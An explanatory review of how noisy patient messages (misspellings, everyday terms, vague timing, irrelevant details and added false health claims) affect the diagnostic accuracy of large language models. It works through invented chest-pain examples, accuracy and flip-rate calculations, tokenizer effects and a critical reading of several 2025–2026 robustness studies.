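# How noisy, everyday patient descriptions affect the diagnostic accuracy of large language models

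## What counts as a noisy patient description and how accuracy is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions. It can suggest a diagnosis from a written account of symptoms, and many people now type their symptoms into one before or instead of seeing a doctor. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on tidy text written by professionals. Patients, by contrast, misspell words, use everyday names for diseases, lose track of dates, wander off the subject and offer their own theories. A noisy description is an account that departs in these ways from complete, orderly clinical prose. Clean text is the comparison version, which states the relevant facts completely and clearly.

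Take an invented man who is having a heart attack. A clinician might record his case like this:

> 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and hypertension. Two hours of central, crushing chest pain radiating to the left arm, with sweating and nausea. Began on climbing stairs; not relieved by rest. No fever or cough.

The same man, frightened and typing on his phone, might write:

> hi im 58 and my chest feels wierd, like somethings sitting on it, started earlier maybe after lunch, i was going up the stairs with the shopping and my wife says i went all sweaty but she fusses, its in my arm too and i feel sick, ive got sugar and blood presure, my dad died like this and im so scared, or maybe its just the curry

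| Clinician's note | Patient's message | Effect on the medical facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard spelling and punctuation | "im", "wierd", "presure", no capitals | Intact |
| Short statements, medical history first | One run-on sentence, medical history near the end | Intact |
| Hypertension, sweating, radiating pain, onset on climbing stairs | "blood presure", "all sweaty", "in my arm too", "going up the stairs" | Intact, in everyday words |
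| Nausea | "i feel sick" | Intact for a British reader; an American may take it to mean ill in general |
| Type 2 diabetes | "sugar" | Clear to a reader who knows the usage, except for the type |
| Central, crushing chest pain | "feels wierd, like somethings sitting on it" | The pressure survives as a comparison; the central position and the word "pain" do not |
| Two hours | "earlier maybe after lunch" | Blurred |
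| Left arm | "my arm" | Side lost |
| Man | No mention, though a wife hints at it | Uncertain |
| Not relieved by rest; no fever or cough | No mention | Lost |
| No mention | "my dad died like this" | New fact: a possible family history of heart disease |
| No mention | "im so scared" | Emotion added |
| No mention | The greeting, the shopping, the wife who fusses | Digression added |
| No mention | "maybe its just the curry" | Mistaken theory added |

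*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test set called the Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark, divides noise into three kinds by the layer of language it affects. Lexical distortion affects the words, as in "wierd" or "sugar". It also covers homophones such as "heel" for "heal", an example that *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) gives alongside the typo "diabtes". Syntactic distortion affects the sentence structure, as in the run-on sentence here that mentions the arm pain after the wife. Semantic distortion affects the meaning, and the clearest example is the curry, because it points towards indigestion.

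Vagueness is a milder semantic fault. A vague statement can be true but fit too many situations, as "earlier" fits both two hours ago and six. Emotional phrasing is harder to classify because it can seem irrelevant and still contain a clue. A sense of dread can accompany a heart attack, so removing the man's fear from the description may remove diagnostic information. Other researchers sort noise by its cause in the patient. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) uses six categories, ranging from poor memory to social stigma.

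### Wording change and content change

For diagnosis, which layer of language changes matters less than whether the medical facts are preserved. A wording change expresses the same medical facts differently. A content change removes, adds or falsifies medical facts, whether or not the experimenter intended it. One practical way to tell them apart is to give a competent clinician only the altered text and ask for the original list of facts. The clinician would immediately recover "hypertension" from "blood presure" but could not recover "left" from "my arm".

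The same kind of edit can remove either recoverable or unrecoverable information. Joshi deleted words from medical questions to imitate forgetful or distracted users, and in one example "scleral icterus and overall quality of life" lost "icterus" and "life". A reader can restore "life" from "quality of", but not "icterus", the yellowing of the eyes that the question was about. An experimenter who reports only the percentage of words deleted doesn't separate these two kinds of change.

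Mansouri and colleagues give "sugar" for diabetes as an example of the vocabulary of patients with limited health literacy. When an experimenter swaps one word for the other in a test case, little more than the wording changes, though the type of diabetes may be lost. Some real patients, however, do not treat the two words as synonyms. Schorling and Saunders (2000), in *Is "sugar" the same as diabetes?*, surveyed 1,031 rural African-Americans and later screened 403 people. Of those who said at the screening that they had "sugar", 31% had answered no when the survey asked about diabetes. People who believed they had "sugar" also thought their condition less serious than those who said "diabetes", and had higher blood glucose. A patient with this belief may well tell a doctor, sincerely, "no diabetes, just a bit of sugar". The denial of diabetes is false, and translating "sugar" as "diabetes"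 corrects it only if the reader lets the second half of the sentence overrule the first.

Timing is the other hard case. Mansouri and colleagues built a simulated patient, a language model that holds a patient's facts and answers a doctor's questions in a set manner. In their example, the patient without noise dates the symptoms to "three days ago, Tuesday morning". With poor memory and limited health literacy turned on, the patient replies, "I don't know... maybe last week?" They treat the confused timeline as legitimate noise and try to block only medical fabrications, such as a symptom or a medicine that the patient's record does not contain. But if Tuesday was three days ago, today is Friday, and "last week" is wrong as well as vague, so this is a content change by the definition above. Its importance depends on the disease, and an error of a few days matters much more for chest pain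 than for a rash that has spread over months. The "maybe" does show that the date is uncertain, which helps a doctor who can ask again but is much less useful in a test that allows only one message and one answer.

### How common such language is

Typing errors are the easiest noise to count, but even those figures are approximate. Joshi cites a figure of roughly 14% for health search queries with typos, which comes from a 2004 paper by Crowell and colleagues on spelling suggestions for medical searches. *Spelling Correction in Healthcare Query-Answer Systems* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar rate of 10–15% for general web searches, taken from another 2004 paper, by Cucerzan and Brill.

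Singh's own count is far higher than 14%, though neither figure describes messages to a chatbot. Singh found at least one error in 61.5% of 104 questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. The gap is probably partly due to length, since a whole message leaves more room for errors than a short search, but the method also contributes. Singh compared each question with an assessor's clean rewrite and flagged words that appeared in neither the rewrite nor a medical vocabulary. For 81.9% of the flagged words, the rewrite had no similar word that could confirm a misspelling, and Singh acknowledges that many may be valid abbreviations or informal expressions. The averages imply about 166 flagged words, so only about 30 have a confirmed correction, and these appear in at most 30 of the 104 questions (29%). The true rate may be higher than 29%, because an assessor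 who drops a misspelled word from the rewrite also removes the evidence.

Mansouri and colleagues state that 36% of US adults have limited health literacy. The figure comes from a 2006 report by Kutner and colleagues on the 2003 National Assessment of Adult Literacy, so it is more than twenty years old. It also measures how well people handle written health material, which is only indirectly related to how they would describe a pain.

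People's recall of their medical history is easier to check when records exist, and stroke is a well-studied example. The usual measure is sensitivity, the share of people with a confirmed stroke who report having had one. The systematic review *Accuracy of Patient Self-Report of Stroke* includes a study of about 90,000 people in which sensitivity was 78% among those under 75 and 69% among those 75 or older. In the review's study with the oldest participants (mean age 84), it was 36%. Mansouri and colleagues cite a much lower figure, 17.4%, from a 2020 study of older adults by Day, Long and Morris. That study compared people's reports with brain scans, which can reveal strokes the person never noticed, so the 17.4% is weak evidence about forgetting and the review's figures are a better guide.

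### What the tests measure

Most medical tests of language models contain no noisy patient descriptions. Mansouri and colleagues point to the field's reliance on standard question sets such as MedQA, whose multiple-choice questions follow the style of the US medical licensing examination. Researchers also use vignettes, which are short written patient cases with a known correct diagnosis. Both come with an answer key, so researchers can easily mark thousands of replies. The survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that naturally noisy patient accounts with confirmed diagnoses are neither public nor easy to gather under privacy rules. Researchers who want noise therefore usually create it by editing clean text or having a second model play the patient, which can unintentionally change the facts.

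Studies also differ in whether they ask the model for a diagnosis, which names the disease, or for triage, which decides how urgently a patient needs care, and where. A model can get one right and the other wrong, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other. For example, a model could correctly identify a heart attack from the message above but advise an appointment next week, and the man may die. If it instead answered "a tear in the aorta", the diagnosis would be wrong, but he would still go to hospital in an ambulance.

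The most common measure of diagnostic accuracy is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's single final diagnosis is correct. A correct diagnosis ranked second counts as wrong. Scoring must also recognize different names for the same disease, such as "heart attack" and "MI" (myocardial infarction). Mansouri and colleagues convert the model's answer and the true diagnosis into standard disease codes, compare the codes, and send borderline cases to another language model. This procedure agreed with human judgments on 96 of 100 pairs of diagnoses.

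To measure the effect of noise, researchers run the same cases in clean and noisy form and subtract one accuracy from the other. The result is in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 70% is 10 points, even though the model has lost an eighth of its correct answers. This difference can hide changed answers, because cases the model newly gets right offset cases it newly gets wrong. The flip rate captures these changes because it is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes when the text is altered, whether or not either answer is right.

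| True diagnosis | Answer to clean text | Answer to noisy text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Heart attack | Heart attack | None |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | None |
| Appendicitis | Appendicitis | Appendicitis | None |
| Migraine | Migraine | Migraine | None |
| Gout | Gout | Gout | None |
| Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism | Panic attack | Right to wrong |
| Kidney stone | Kidney stone | Muscle strain | Right to wrong |
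| Shingles | Contact dermatitis | Shingles | Wrong to right |
| Asthma | Bronchitis | Asthma | Wrong to right |
| Gallstones | Gastritis | Acid reflux | Wrong to wrong |

The model scores 7 out of 10 on each version, so the drop is zero points, but five answers changed, which is a flip rate of 50%. In general, the drop is the losses minus the gains, divided by the number of cases. The flip rate is the sum of losses, gains and switches between two wrong answers, divided by the same number, so it can never be smaller than the drop. Neither measure accounts for how serious an error is. The patient with a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) whom the model now sends home with a diagnosis of panic attack counts as much as the patient whose shingles it now diagnoses correctly. Flips can also occur without noise, because many models generate words partly at random and may answer the same text differently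 on a second run.

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, switched that randomness off and reported both flip rate and accuracy for four small models. In one condition they replaced medical terms with everyday ones, and in the other they put a false health claim, labelled as unsupported, before the question. With the false claims, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano had nearly the same flip rate, about 19.5%, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. Zhao and Yang infer that GPT-4.1-Nano abandoned more correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched between wrong ones. The totals are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because they don't separate changes from wrong to right answers from switches between wrong answers.

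Averaged over all four models and three tasks, everyday wording lowered scores by 1.4 points and the false claims lowered them by 7.2. Only one of the tasks, a set of 100 MedQA questions, resembles diagnosis. On that task, the average loss was 2.25 points for everyday wording and 3.5 for false claims, a difference of about one question per model. Most of the overall difference came from the other two tasks, sorting tweets by their attitude to COVID-19 vaccines and answering research questions with yes, no or maybe. The overall averages therefore don't clearly show that content changes harm diagnosis more than wording changes do.

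## Why a change of wording can change a diagnosis

A noisy description can lead to a wrong diagnosis because it contains less evidence about the disease, or because the model fails to use evidence that is still there. When facts are missing or false, even a perfect model would be less accurate, unless it could ask the patient. A better model could recover any accuracy lost to a change of wording alone, because the text still contains the same evidence.

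### Lost evidence

In this invented example, 100 people have chest trouble. Twenty are having a heart attack and the other 80 have only acid reflux, so the probability of a heart attack before anyone describes a symptom (the prior) is 0.2. A precise symptom, such as crushing pain that spreads to the left arm, occurs in 50% of the heart attacks and 5% of the reflux cases. A vague one, "my chest feels funny", occurs in 90% of the heart attacks and 80% of the reflux cases.

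| What the patient reports | Heart attacks | Reflux cases | Chance of a heart attack | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise symptom present | 10 | 4 | 71% | Heart attack | 10 |
| Precise symptom absent | 10 | 76 | 12% | Reflux | 76 |
| Vague symptom present | 18 | 64 | 22% | Reflux | 64 |
| Vague symptom absent | 2 | 16 | 11% | Reflux | 16 |

The most accurate strategy is to name the more likely disease in each row. With the precise symptom, this gives 86 correct answers out of 100 and finds half of the heart attacks. With the vague symptom, reflux is more likely whether or not the patient's chest feels funny, so the strategy amounts to answering "reflux" for every patient, which gives 80 correct answers and finds none of the heart attacks.

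The vague symptom still raises the chance of a heart attack from 20% to 22%, which could change the diagnosis when combined with other symptoms. The vagueness matters less for triage than for diagnosis, because a sensible doctor wouldn't send home a patient with a 22% chance of a heart attack just because reflux is more likely.

In decision theory, blurring the evidence cannot raise the best average score that a reader, human or machine, can achieve. Blurring means replacing a precise account with a vaguer one, using no further information about the patient. If a reader scores 83% on the blurred accounts, anyone with the precise accounts can match that score by blurring them in the same way and applying that reader's method. The chest example is almost exactly a case of blurring. If everyone with the crushing pain and 79% of everyone else say only "my chest feels funny", the phrase occurs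 in 89.5% of heart attacks and 80% of reflux cases.

The result holds only on average, because blurring helps some individual patients. Four people with reflux have the crushing pain, and the guesser wrongly diagnoses them with heart attacks. With the vague symptom, it gets those four right but misses ten heart attacks it had found before, so accuracy drops by 6 points while the flip rate is 14%. The result also applies only to the best possible reader. A real model that misinterprets a precise detail may well score higher without it.

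Ordinary symptom words can be vague. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* gives the example of "dizzy", which may mean that the patient feels the room spinning, is unsteady or feels faint. These sensations tend to have different causes. A model that must answer from one message has to allow for all three meanings.

Sonnenberg and Gogel (2002) argue in *Translating vague complaints into precise symptoms* that a vague presentation makes a symptom less useful for telling diseases apart and lowers the probability of a correct diagnosis, according to the summary in *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026). Hertwig, Meier and colleagues (2013) cite the same paper in *Correlates of Diagnostic Accuracy in Patients with Nonspecific Complaints* and add that nonspecific complaints probably lower the upper limit on accuracy, because a symptom like fatigue occurs in so many diseases.

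Hertwig and colleagues also gave 112 physicians six written histories of emergency patients with complaints such as weakness and tiredness, plus one history of a heart attack with typical chest pain. All but one physician (99%) diagnosed the heart attack. On the other six histories, an average of 34% put the correct diagnosis first, ranging from 14% to 64%. The gap is large, but it rests on a single comparison case. Emergency physicians wrote all the histories, so the vagueness came more from the illnesses than from the patients' wording. The experiment therefore supports the claim that nonspecific symptoms limit accuracy, but it doesn't show whether typos or everyday words do.

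### Evidence that the model fails to use

Giving the same noisy texts to several readers can help show whether the noise removed facts or the model failed to use the facts that remain. If a clinician reaches 85% accuracy, the texts contain enough information for at least 85%, and a model that scores 70% is failing to use some of it. If every reader does worse than on the clean text, the noise has probably removed facts needed for the diagnosis, although all the readers might share a weakness.

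Misspelling is the easiest failure to trace because it visibly changes the model's input. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the model receives these tokens instead of letters. Most models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. To build the list, this method starts from single bytes (roughly, characters) and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text.

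A typo stops the tokenizer from merging a word's letters into its usual tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". The model then receives two tokens whose associations have nothing to do with youth. In a worse example from *LiteToken* (2026), an extra "s" turns "assembly" into "ass" and "sembly", and the second piece is so rare that a model may have learned very little about it. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong character can break up a familiar word, while those that already use smaller pieces split the text more consistently.

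The model can still recover the meaning of a misspelled word. Its layers of computation combine neighbouring tokens and draw on the rest of the sentence, so "presure" after "blood" may not cause any trouble. Tsuji and colleagues measured how often this recovery works on a task unrelated to medicine, in which a model had to supply the word that matched a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only definitions that a model answered correctly and with high confidence, then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% in the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), to 93% in the 9-billion version, and to 95% in the 27-billion version.

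These losses are probably larger than those a single typo in a patient's message would cause. A short definition gives the model little context for working out the original word, and the experimenters altered the most important word, whereas a patient is as likely to misspell "yesterday" as "chest".

Tsuji and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that repair typos. They switched off the 0.5% of its units, or neurons, that responded most specifically to typos. In the smallest Gemma model, accuracy on the misspelt definitions fell from 86% to 73%. But accuracy on the clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons can't only be correcting spelling. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that they also handle grammar and word structure in general.

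The wrong letters in a misspelt word probably do much of the harm, because they remove part of what the model needs to recognize the word. The way the word is split is unlikely to explain all of it. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split, but rare words are the ones that split, and a text full of rare words may be hard for other reasons. *Broken Tokens?* isolates the effect of splitting better by dividing correctly spelt words in unusual places, for example "cat" into "c" and "at", and finds that models are robust to this. Splitting also cannot explain the harm from a typo that produces another real word, such as "heal" for "heel", because the model then receives ordinary text with the wrong meaning.

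Typos change the tokens, and Tsuji and colleagues showed that typos can lower accuracy on general vocabulary. The idea that altered tokens explain why a diagnosis changes is still conjecture, because none of these experiments tested diagnosis.

Irrelevant details could also cause errors because a model predicts each word of its answer from all of the text before it. If a detail often appears near the name of a disease in the training text, mentioning it can make the model more likely to name that disease. The frightened man's mention of curry would then favour indigestion over a heart attack. A perfect reader could ignore an extra detail that is true. Models do make errors after irrelevant details, but this explanation is a plausible guess.

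Doctors may have the same difficulty. One case history used by Hertwig and colleagues described a woman whose tiredness was caused by the sedative Valium, and mentioned her quarrel with the neighbours over a clothesline. Thirty-five of the 112 physicians listed the quarrel as a crucial clue, and only one of the 35 reached the right diagnosis. Psychiatric disorders were among the most frequent wrong answers. Across the six histories, physicians who relied on all the clues that experts considered diagnostic, and on nothing else, were right 93% of the time, compared with 65% for those who also counted other details. These figures don't prove that the quarrel misled anyone, because the physicians wrote down their diagnoses and clues together, and someone who had already settled on depression would naturally list the quarrel.

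A model may also associate a diagnosis less strongly with everyday phrasing than with the medical term, even when a doctor would treat the two as the same symptom. Much of the medical text that models learn from is formal, so "orthopnea", the term for breathlessness when lying flat, may have appeared near "heart failure" much more often than "I have to sleep propped up on pillows" did. This too is conjecture, and an obvious objection is that the internet also contains a great deal of writing by patients.

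### A test inside the model

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested part of this idea by varying the register, a style of language tied to a setting, while trying to keep the medical content fixed. They paired each of 500 exam-style questions from MedQA with its correct answer and, separately, with one wrong answer. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four registers, which made 4,000 texts. They asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether the answer in each text was medically correct.

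The main measurement used the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text, rather than the models' replies. Mishra and colleagues scored these states with a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. They chose the weights so that correct answers scored high and wrong answers scored low on the textbook versions of 400 questions, then applied the probe to the other 100 questions in all four registers. If the probe still separates right from wrong answers in a new register, the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers in much the same way as they do with textbook wording.

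AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the probe's performance. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Here it measures how well the probe detects an internal signal of correctness, not how accurately the model diagnoses. A model may contain the signal and still give a wrong answer, and a patient's message does not come with a proposed diagnosis for the probe to check.

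The table gives the averages over the four models, with one published example rewritten in each register. It also gives each register's perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 8.6 means that the model's uncertainty at each token was about the same as in a choice among 8.6 equally likely tokens.

| Register | AUROC | Loss | Perplexity | Example |
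|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | – | 8.6 | Asks for the "most frequently encountered etiology" (cause) of right-sided heart failure |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.047 | 13.1 | Says "My dad was told he has" the condition and asks "what usually causes it?" |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.079 | 51.6 | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.144 | 62.0 | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" |

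Mishra and colleagues report a mean loss of 0.095, although the three losses in the table average 0.09. The largest loss came from clinical shorthand, which professionals write, and the smallest from patient language. The margins of error for patient language overlapped with those for textbook prose in all four models. The registers rank in the same order by perplexity as by loss, which suggests that unfamiliar style matters more than whether a layperson is writing, but four registers are too few to establish this.

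The "patient" register is also tidier than the language of many patients. It consists of grammatical sentences in everyday words, while the message from the man with the heart attack is closer to the colloquial register. The example is a question about the cause of a disease that a doctor has already named, so answering it doesn't require working out a diagnosis from symptoms.

The rewriting model was meant to preserve content, but it corrected the wrong answers unless its instructions included an example of an error left in place. Even with that example, some rewrites were unfaithful, but removing the questions whose wrong answers had been rewritten unfaithfully changed the mean loss by at most 0.0023. The choice of layer affected the loss more. The table uses the layer that worked best for each model and register. When Mishra and colleagues chose the layer using textbook prose alone, the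 mean loss rose to 0.160.

They also repeated the test on 100 questions rewritten by another model, Gemini 3 Flash, and found a mean loss of 0.079 with the same ordering of registers. The order changes in their fuller results for those rewrites, which include questions used to train the probe. Patient language has the lowest average AUROC there, at 0.73, compared with 0.76 for clinical shorthand. The evidence that shorthand is harder than patient language is therefore weaker than the evidence that the overall loss is modest.

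Part of the loss comes from the probe rather than the models. When Mishra and colleagues trained another probe on an equal mixture of the four registers, AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook registers and fell by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. The largest gains were on clinical notes, 0.122 in one model and 0.127 in another. The models had not changed, so their hidden states must already have contained this part of the signal in a form the textbook probe missed. A probe trained on patient language alone did about as well overall, averaging 0.728 over the four registers against 0.729 for the mixture.

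Scores were steadier when Mishra and colleagues used a measure closer to the models' replies, the probability that a model itself gave to the answer "Yes". On this measure, the change of register lowered the score by 0.063. A change of exam had a larger effect than any of these, lowering the textbook probe's score by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions.

Mishra and colleagues also applied the textbook probe to 84 unedited questions that members of the public had posted online and clinicians had answered. AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, close to their scores on the artificial patient and colloquial texts. Gemma-3-4B scored only 0.606, and Gemma-2-2B scored 0.542, little better than chance. In the two larger models, at least, the signal does not depend on the style of an AI rewriter. The smaller models' poor results are harder to interpret, because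 online forum questions differ from exam questions in many ways besides register.

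## Experiments with typos, missing words and everyday terms

Hidden states can show that a change of style disturbs a model, but patients see only the answer. The most direct way to test the effect on answers is to alter letters or words in a fixed set of medical texts by a rule, then compare the model's accuracy on the original and altered versions. Only the edit differs between them, so it must be the cause of any consistent drop in accuracy. Comparing exam questions with real patients' messages can't isolate the effect of language, because the illnesses differ too.

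The method isolates the effect of wording only if the rule leaves the medical facts alone, and many rules don't.

### Typos, homophones and deleted words

Joshi's three rules introduced typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the characters, replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the words with homophones, and deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. Even the lowest typo rate is heavy, at roughly one wrong letter in every two words of ordinary English. By comparison, Singh flagged fewer than two words per question in messages from the public.

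The models were a GPT model from OpenAI, Meta's Llama, and BlueBERT, an older and much smaller model trained on medical text. All three sorted tweets by emotion and medical abstracts by type of disease. GPT and Llama also answered questions about a medical note.

Joshi reports 270 results. In 151 of them (56%) the score rose or fell by less than 5% of its original value, and in 15 it fell by more than half, which Joshi calls catastrophic. However, these are not 270 separate experiments. There were 72 combinations of model, task, rule and rate, and Joshi scored each with three or four measures, such as accuracy and recall, that tend to move together. Counting each combination once gives almost the same share of stable or better results (40 of 72) and shows more clearly which rule did the damage:

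| Edit | Better | Stable | Worse | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deletion never helped, and it caused all four of the catastrophic drops, as one would expect of a change that removes content. Joshi's program altered only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but it calculated the rate from all the words in the text. The invented sentence "He woke with severe pain in his chest and arm" has ten words, five of them eligible. At the 10% rate the program removes one of the five, perhaps "chest". At the 50% rate it removes all five and leaves "He with in his and". No clinician could recover the symptom from that, so a lower score is little evidence of how well a model handles untidy language.

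The comparison between the rules is also uneven because, at their highest rates, deletion affected half the words and homophones affected fewer than a third. Deletion's greater harm may therefore come partly from affecting more words.

The GPT model produced 34 of the 38 improved results and 12 of the 15 catastrophic ones, so its scores were more volatile than those of the other two models. One of its scores improved because it failed to recognise a cancer. An abstract about gallbladder cancer had the official label "digestive system disease", and the model first answered "neoplasm" (tumour), which the answer key counts as wrong although gallbladder cancer is a tumour. When the program altered "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the official answer instead.

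None of the three tasks involves making a diagnosis from a patient's own account. Sorting abstracts comes closest, but an abstract usually names the disease, and the model only has to put it in one of three categories. Twelve of the 15 catastrophic results came from the tweets, where a deleted word can easily be the one that expressed the emotion. The experiment is decent evidence that models tolerate a good deal of misspelling, even though a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, but it doesn't measure the effect on diagnosis.

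### Everyday words for medical terms

Replacing medical terms with everyday ones is closer to a pure wording change. Zhao and Yang took their replacements from the Consumer Health Vocabulary, a dictionary that matches medical terms to the words laypeople use. The average losses of 1.4 points for everyday terms and 7.2 for false claims cover all three of their tasks. On the 100 MedQA questions alone, the results varied from model to model:

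| Model | Original wording | Everyday terms | False claim added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 60% | 56% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 72% | 73% | 68% |

Of the net 14 correct answers lost to false claims, Mistral alone accounts for 11. Everyday terms never cost a model more than four.

Differences this small could be due to chance. Zhao and Yang give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true scores that fit the sample reasonably well, for each model's 300 answers over the three tasks. Llama's interval was 64.2–74.6% with the original wording and 62.5–73.0% with everyday terms, and the other models' intervals overlap just as much. In their table, only Mistral's interval for false claims does not overlap its original interval, although Zhao and Yang write that this is true of all the models.

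Overlapping intervals are a crude test here, because each model answered the same questions twice. Only the questions that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other are evidence of the edit's effect. Llama and Mistral each lost a net four exam questions with everyday terms. The evidence for a loss would be strongest if only four answers changed, all from right to wrong, because further changes that cancelled out would weaken it. Even then, if changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. So none of the four models shows a clear loss on exam questions from everyday terms, although an average loss of two or three points is quite possible.

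In one question, about a patient with lupus and a clot in a deep vein, the edit renamed two laboratory measures, "prothrombin time" (how long the blood takes to clot in a particular test) and "platelets". Llama and Mistral switched from the right answer to a wrong one, while the other two models kept the right answer. Zhao and Yang attribute the errors to the terms in the question no longer matching those in the answer options. This particular failure is specific to the exam format, because patients who write to a chatbot don't supply answer options.

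Renaming a test can also remove information. An everyday phrase like "clotting test" could mean either the prothrombin time or the partial thromboplastin time. The difference matters in lupus, because the antibodies that cause clots typically lengthen the partial thromboplastin time but not the prothrombin time. A rule that seems to change only the wording may therefore change the content of questions whose answers depend on a technical term.

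The false claims were an unusual content change because they were about health in general and did not alter the facts about the patient. Zhao and Yang took them from collections of misinformation, largely about COVID-19, and chose for each question a claim that shared some of its distinctive words. A claim that natural immunity is always better than immunity from a vaccine led all four models to misjudge a pro-vaccine tweet. A claim about intensive care, placed before a question about lung cancer survival in men and women, made three of the models change their answer from "yes" to "maybe". Neither claim resembles a patient wrongly denying a fever, so the 7.2-point loss is a poor guide to how false statements about symptoms would affect accuracy.

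A larger test found even less harm from everyday wording. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) reworded factual multiple-choice health questions into casual language and tested 13 models on both versions in 15 languages. The languages were grouped by how much text exists to train models on: eight with a lot, such as English, Hindi and Arabic; three in the middle, such as Bengali; and four with little, such as Somali. Comparing each model's two scores in each group gives 39 comparisons. Accuracy was one point lower with the casual wording in 18 of them, the same in 20, and two points higher in one.

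The choice of language made far more difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% in the first group with either wording, 61% in the middle group, and 45% in the last, where casual wording lowered its score to 44%. A Somali speaker would apparently gain much more from switching to English than from learning medical terms. However, a version of Llama trained on the output of another model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 80% in the first group and 86% in the last, an odd result that casts some doubt on the comparison between languages.

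Ghosh and colleagues tested medical knowledge more than diagnosis. A factual question usually contains one or two medical terms, and a model that recognizes them can answer. A case history requires the model to weigh a dozen findings against each other, so there are more places where a misread word could change the answer. In a separate test, they also misspelled medical terms, such as "metormin" for the diabetes drug metformin. But there they measured how similar the model's replies were before and after the misspelling, and a reply can change a great deal without becoming less accurate.

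### Changed answers behind stable scores

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, counted changed answers as well as correct ones, and did more than the studies above to keep the facts unchanged when rewording questions. They started with 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA and half from DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in ten ways, including from clinical to everyday language, with instructions not to change any number, negation, date, side of the body or degree of severity.

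Three other models then checked whether each rewrite followed logically from the original and the original from the rewrite. A rewrite had to satisfy at least two of the models to pass. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 224 failed, or about one in nine. Some of these may have been sound, because automatic checkers can be too strict, but so many failures suggest that a model told to preserve every fact may not always do so. Two language models and a clinician reviewed the rest, after which 1,761 remained.

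Sixteen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the original and rewritten questions. Alkaeed and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, so answers did not vary randomly between runs. The models changed their answers on 7% to 17% of the rewrites. Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer on 7% of the rewrites in DiagnosisQA and 12% in MedQA. On 26% of the MedQA questions, it was right with some wordings and wrong with others.

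Everyday language was among the more disruptive rewrites, particularly on MedQA. Rephrasing the question itself was at least as disruptive, while spelling out abbreviations or switching to the passive voice had little effect. The models therefore seem to be sensitive to phrasing in general, including everyday words. Some of the sensitivity came from storing each model's parameters at reduced precision to save memory. When the experimenters repeated the test at full precision, Llama's flip rate on DiagnosisQA dropped from 7% to 3%, but most of the other models they retested changed less.

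The answer options kept their original wording throughout, so a question rewritten in everyday terms could stop matching the wording of its options, as in the lupus case. This mismatch may have caused some of the flips.

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion on weaker evidence. Alkaeed tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a dataset drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and concluded that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when sentence structure changed. GPT-3.5 normally scores far below 98% on these questions. The figures roughly match a row in the results for the "response rate", the share of replies that are valid, which fell from 99.2% to 94.2% for GPT-3.5. A valid reply can still be wrong, so the drop of about four or five points is probably not a loss of diagnostic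 accuracy.

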